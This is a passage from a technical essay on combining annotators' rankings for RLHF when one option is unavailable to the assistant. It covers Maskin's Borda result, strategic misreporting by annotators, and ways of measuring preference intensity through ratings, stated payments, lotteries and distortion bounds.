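The argument also assumes that the observer cannot tell the options apart. Maskin defends this assumption for a rule that society adopts before knowing what it will be used for. A developer often knows more, for instance that X came from a much stronger model and is probably the best response. If an annotator still ranks B above X, she probably values B very highly, so the Borda rule, which spaces ranks evenly, may understate her preference for B.

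Maskin's modified condition compares two sets of rankings. If every person orders a pair of options the same way in both, with the same number of options between them, the collective order of that pair must also be the same in both. In the booking example, opinions about X can therefore affect the order of A and B only through whether people put X between them. If the forty moved X from the middle of their rankings to the top, A would beat B by 60 points to 40. A would also win by 20 points if they moved X to the bottom, so B wins only when they rank X in the middle.

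The modified condition still prevents spoilers. If the 25% of voters who put Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would win with 60% of first choices. But none of these voters ranked Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the move, so under the condition it can't affect the order of those two. The condition also rules out instant-runoff voting, the method Freedman favours for simulated juries.

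Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only one that meets the modified condition and six others. The rule must:

- work for every set of rankings;
- treat all people alike;
- treat all options alike;
- respond in an option's favour when people move it up;
- keep an option first when it combines separate groups that each produce the same collective ranking, without ties, with that option on top;
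- never jump from one strict order of two options to the opposite order without passing through a tie.

Nearly all standard voting rules meet these six conditions, so the modified condition is what sets the Borda rule apart.

Part of the proof applies directly to the booking example. Imagine a large population split equally among three rankings: X over A over B, A over B over X, and B over X over A. The three options must tie by symmetry, because each ranking is a rotation of the others. Two-thirds of the population put A directly above B, and one-third put B above A with X in between. Under the modified condition, A and B must tie whenever a population has those shares. In the booking data, only 60% put A directly above B, and 40% put B above A with X in between. B has more support than it needs for a tie, so it must rank above A.

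But requiring all options to be treated alike is questionable when one of them is unavailable. Maskin mentions two ways of thinking about a missing option, and they lead to different results. He reports that Arrow saw a collective ranking as a contingency plan, in which society moves to its second choice if the first isn't feasible. On that view, the assistant should fall back on B. But when Maskin explains spoilers, he treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. If all one hundred annotators put X last, A beats B by 160 points to 140. The case for counting opinions about X therefore rests on the inference about intensity, and the theorem adds little to it.

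The Borda rule also compares the intensity of different people's preferences, although none of the conditions explicitly requires this. Maskin points out that one person's two-place preference exactly cancels two people's one-place preferences. In the booking example, the forty therefore count as much as eighty people who rank A directly above B.

### Rules other than Borda

Maskin's proof needs the condition about combining groups. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that without it, rules other than the Borda count are possible when there are exactly three options. His rule meets the modified condition, respects unanimity, treats all people equally and all options equally, and never penalises an option for gaining support.

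The rule sorts annotators into two groups by whether their rankings run clockwise or anticlockwise when the options are placed in a circle in the order X, A, B. It calculates each group's Borda lead, multiplies it by the sum of 2 and the group's share of all annotators, and adds the results. Points from the larger group therefore count for more.

For example, suppose 59 annotators rank A directly above B, 21 rank B over X over A, and 20 rank B directly above A. Under the Borda rule, B gains 62 points on A and A gains 59 on B, so B wins by three. The first two sets of annotators are in the clockwise group, where A leads by 17 points. B leads by 20 points in the other group. Gendler's rule multiplies A's lead by 2.8 and B's lead by 2.2, giving 47.6 and 44, so A wins.

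This doesn't help A in the original booking example. All one hundred annotators are in the clockwise group there, so Gendler's rule gives the same result as Borda and puts B ahead.

The exception disappears when there are more than three options. Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that, with a finite number of voters, only three rules meet the modified condition and treat all people equally and all options equally: the Borda rule, its reverse, and a rule that declares every option tied. Of these, only the Borda rule respects unanimity. The proof doesn't need Maskin's condition about combining groups, so it strengthens his case for most real datasets, which contain more than three responses. It doesn't show that annotators' values are evenly spaced.

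### Ranking X dishonestly

The main objection to counting opinions about X is that annotators can misreport them. Suppose the forty actually rank B over A over X because they don't trust the assistant to make bookings. If everyone ranks honestly, A beats B by 100 points to 80, and the assistant gives instructions. If the forty claim to prefer X to A, A falls to 60 points while B stays at 80, and the assistant drafts their message. Each false ranking takes one point from A, so B would win if only 21 of the forty did this.

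This tactic is risky in an ordinary election, because voters who promote a candidate they dislike may help that candidate win. Here the forty risk nothing, because the assistant can't choose X. Their false rankings are also identical to the honest ones in the original booking example, so the developer can't tell from the data whether the forty feel strongly about B or are misreporting their preferences to exploit the rule.

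The sixty could respond by claiming to rank A over X over B, which would give A 120 points and B 80, the same ratio as the 60 to 40 majority. X no longer provides information about intensity if everyone exaggerates, and honest annotators lose influence if only some do. Extra unavailable options make the exaggeration worse, because an annotator who puts four of them between B and A gives B a five-point lead.

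Telling annotators what the assistant can do, which otherwise improves their judgements, also tells them which options they can safely misplace.

Ordinary RLHF has a similar weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences give annotators reasons to misreport. With one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, an annotator who strongly disagrees with everyone else gets her way by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including her. Annotators can use an unavailable option in much the same way.

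Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. Such a method must either always follow one annotator or always choose between the same two outcomes. If A and B are always the only available options, the second restriction excludes no available option. Deleting X and taking a majority vote then gives nobody a reason to lie.

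For larger menus, one proposed method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median weight for each feature, with some allowance for uncertainty. Under restrictive assumptions, annotators gain less from lying as each of them judges more examples. But a median largely ignores how far anyone is from the middle, so this method also discards much of the information about how strong each annotator's preferences are.

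Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what dishonest annotators could do, but they don't measure how often annotators are dishonest. Dishonesty is probably rare among paid annotators, who usually have no stake in which response wins, see only a small part of the data, and don't know how the developer will combine their answers. Quality checks may also discourage unusual rankings. Haste and a wish to agree with other annotators are probably bigger problems.

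Strategic ranking is more likely when the public takes part, because participants may use the assistant themselves or belong to a group with a view on what it should say. They can coordinate, and if the developer publishes the rule, they can work out how to exploit it. A developer should assume that some participants will rank strategically in a public vote on a contested subject.

### Measuring intensity without X

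A developer can ask about intensity directly, using only responses the assistant can give. Ratings are the most familiar method. Suppose the sixty give A a 7 and B a 5 out of 10, while the forty give B a 9 and A a 3. B has the higher total, 660 to 540. Opinions about X don't affect the calculation, so the method satisfies INFA, provided that annotators haven't lowered their ratings of A after seeing a booking.

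Ratings are easy to exaggerate. If everyone gives their preferred response a 10 and the other a 1, A wins by 640 to 460, so the majority decides again. Maskin considers this a more serious problem for ratings than for rankings, because people have a reason to exaggerate ratings even when there are only two options. Even honest ratings are hard to compare, since one person's 7 may be another's 9, and the step from 1 to 2 may mean less than the step from 4 to 5.

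Money provides a scale with more consistent steps. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The annotators reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer per example than an ordinary comparison. The reward model then learns to match the amounts by minimising

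$$\sum_i \big(r(y'_i) - r(y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

where w_i is the amount an annotator would pay to move from response y_i to response y′_i. If the sixty would each pay $1 to get A instead of B, and the forty would each pay $2 to get B instead of A, the best fit puts B ahead by $0.20. A would lead if the forty would pay less than $1.50.

The amounts contain information that ordinary comparisons miss. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. They also prove that no method based only on comparisons can always find the model a person likes best, because two people can agree on every comparison but disagree about which improvements matter more.

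The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, the win rate was 5.9% with the amounts and 3.8% without them. Both rates are low, and DPO did better on style.

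The annotators never paid anything, so their stated amounts may differ from what they would pay. People with more money may also name larger amounts. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but this also removes real differences between someone who cares a lot about most responses and someone who cares little. They treat the goal as satisfying the developer's preferences, so their results don't show that payments settle disagreements between people fairly.

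Lotteries are another way to measure intensity. To find a, the developer could offer one of the sixty a choice between getting instructions for sure and a gamble that gives her a booking with probability p and a message otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, then a is 0.7. That question involves X, but a refusal can replace X because the assistant can always refuse.

Suppose that, out of a hundred people, sixty prefer A to B, forty prefer B to A, and everyone prefers both to a refusal. The sixty are indifferent between a certain B and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of a refusal, so B is worth 0.9 to them on a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for their favourite. If the same method shows that A is worth 0.3 to the forty, the averages are 0.72 for A and 0.94 for B. B has the higher average because the sixty would lose only 0.1 by getting B, while the forty would lose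 0.7 by getting A.

Lottery answers also reflect attitudes to risk. A cautious person may demand a very high chance of A before giving up a guaranteed B, even if she likes A much more. Maskin doubts that such attitudes should influence a choice that involves no risk. People may also find these questions difficult, and even perfect answers don't show that one person's scale can be compared with another's. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery-based ratings of language models for future work.

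A developer who has only rankings can still calculate how much value could be lost by relying on them. Boutilier and colleagues measure this with distortion, which is the value of the best option divided by the value of the chosen one, in the worst case consistent with the rankings. If there are 100 options and each person's values add up to 1, then for some sets of rankings no rule, even one that chooses at random, can guarantee more than 30% of the best possible value.

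The guarantee in the booking example depends on how each person's values are scaled. If each person's values for A and B add up to 1, choosing A guarantees 43% of the best possible value, and choosing B guarantees 25%. Choosing A with 57% probability and B otherwise guarantees 68% on average. If each person's values instead run from 0 for the worst of all three options to 1 for the best, choosing A guarantees nothing, because the sixty might consider it no better than B, and choosing B guarantees 67%. The developer therefore still has to choose a scale, as in the original calculation.

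In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) adapt the measure to RLHF. They assume that each person follows her own Bradley–Terry model. She assigns each response a value from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how reliably she chooses the response she values more. If β is 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

If each person supplies one comparison, they prove that every method has a distortion of at least

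$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for some populations. With β = 5, this is about 2.5, so some populations get no more than 39% of the best possible average value. Maximal lotteries achieve this bound. The Borda rule's distortion can be about twice as large when β is high. The problem can become much worse when training also has to keep the system close to its starting behaviour. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before.

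Under this model, the developer could measure intensity by asking one person the same question many times and counting how often the answer changes. But a real person would probably remember their previous answer. They might also choose consistently because a small difference is obvious, as with the spelling mistake. Gölz and colleagues give guarantees for the worst-case population, so their results don't show whether A or B is better for these one hundred people.

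### Which abilities people want

Deleting X also removes evidence about what the developer should build. All one hundred annotators prefer a booking to instructions, and sixty prefer it to a message. If each annotator's values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average value is 0.8 for a booking, 0.4 for the message and 0.3 for the instructions. Adding the booking tool would then raise the average by 0.4, four times the gain from choosing the message over the instructions.

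Demand for the tool also depends on what the assistant does without it. Everyone would prefer a booking to instructions, but forty people would prefer a drafted message to a booking. The developer should therefore record which response people compared with X, how many requests were affected, the date, and why X was unavailable.

When an option is unavailable because of a policy, a ranking of answers can't show whether people object to the policy. An annotator may like an answer that names a medical dose but still accept a rule against giving doses, because she worries about what other users would do with the answer. Someone else may rank the answer last but think the assistant should be allowed to give it. The developer should therefore ask separately whether people support the rule, and why. The people a rule is meant to protect may not be the users who request such answers, so the developer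 may need to consult a wider group.

The developer can keep these answers from affecting the assistant's current behaviour by collecting them after people have compared the available responses and storing them in a separate dataset. The assistant's reward model should never be trained on that dataset. Any model that predicts demand for new tools should be separate from the reward model, because shared parameters would let opinions about X change the scores of A and B.

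The developer can test the separation by reversing every recorded judgement about X, retraining the assistant's reward model with the same settings and random seed, and comparing the available responses' scores before and after. If any score changes by more than it normally varies between training runs, judgements about X are still affecting the scores, perhaps through a filter that removes annotators who disagree with the majority.

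If the assistant later gains a booking tool, the developer can use the old judgements to decide which comparisons to collect first. The old judgements shouldn't replace new ones, because people will then be judging real bookings instead of descriptions of them.

Keeping separate records also makes lying less attractive. If the forty falsely claim to prefer a booking to instructions, they no longer improve the chances of getting their message, and they make the developer more likely to build a tool they don't want.
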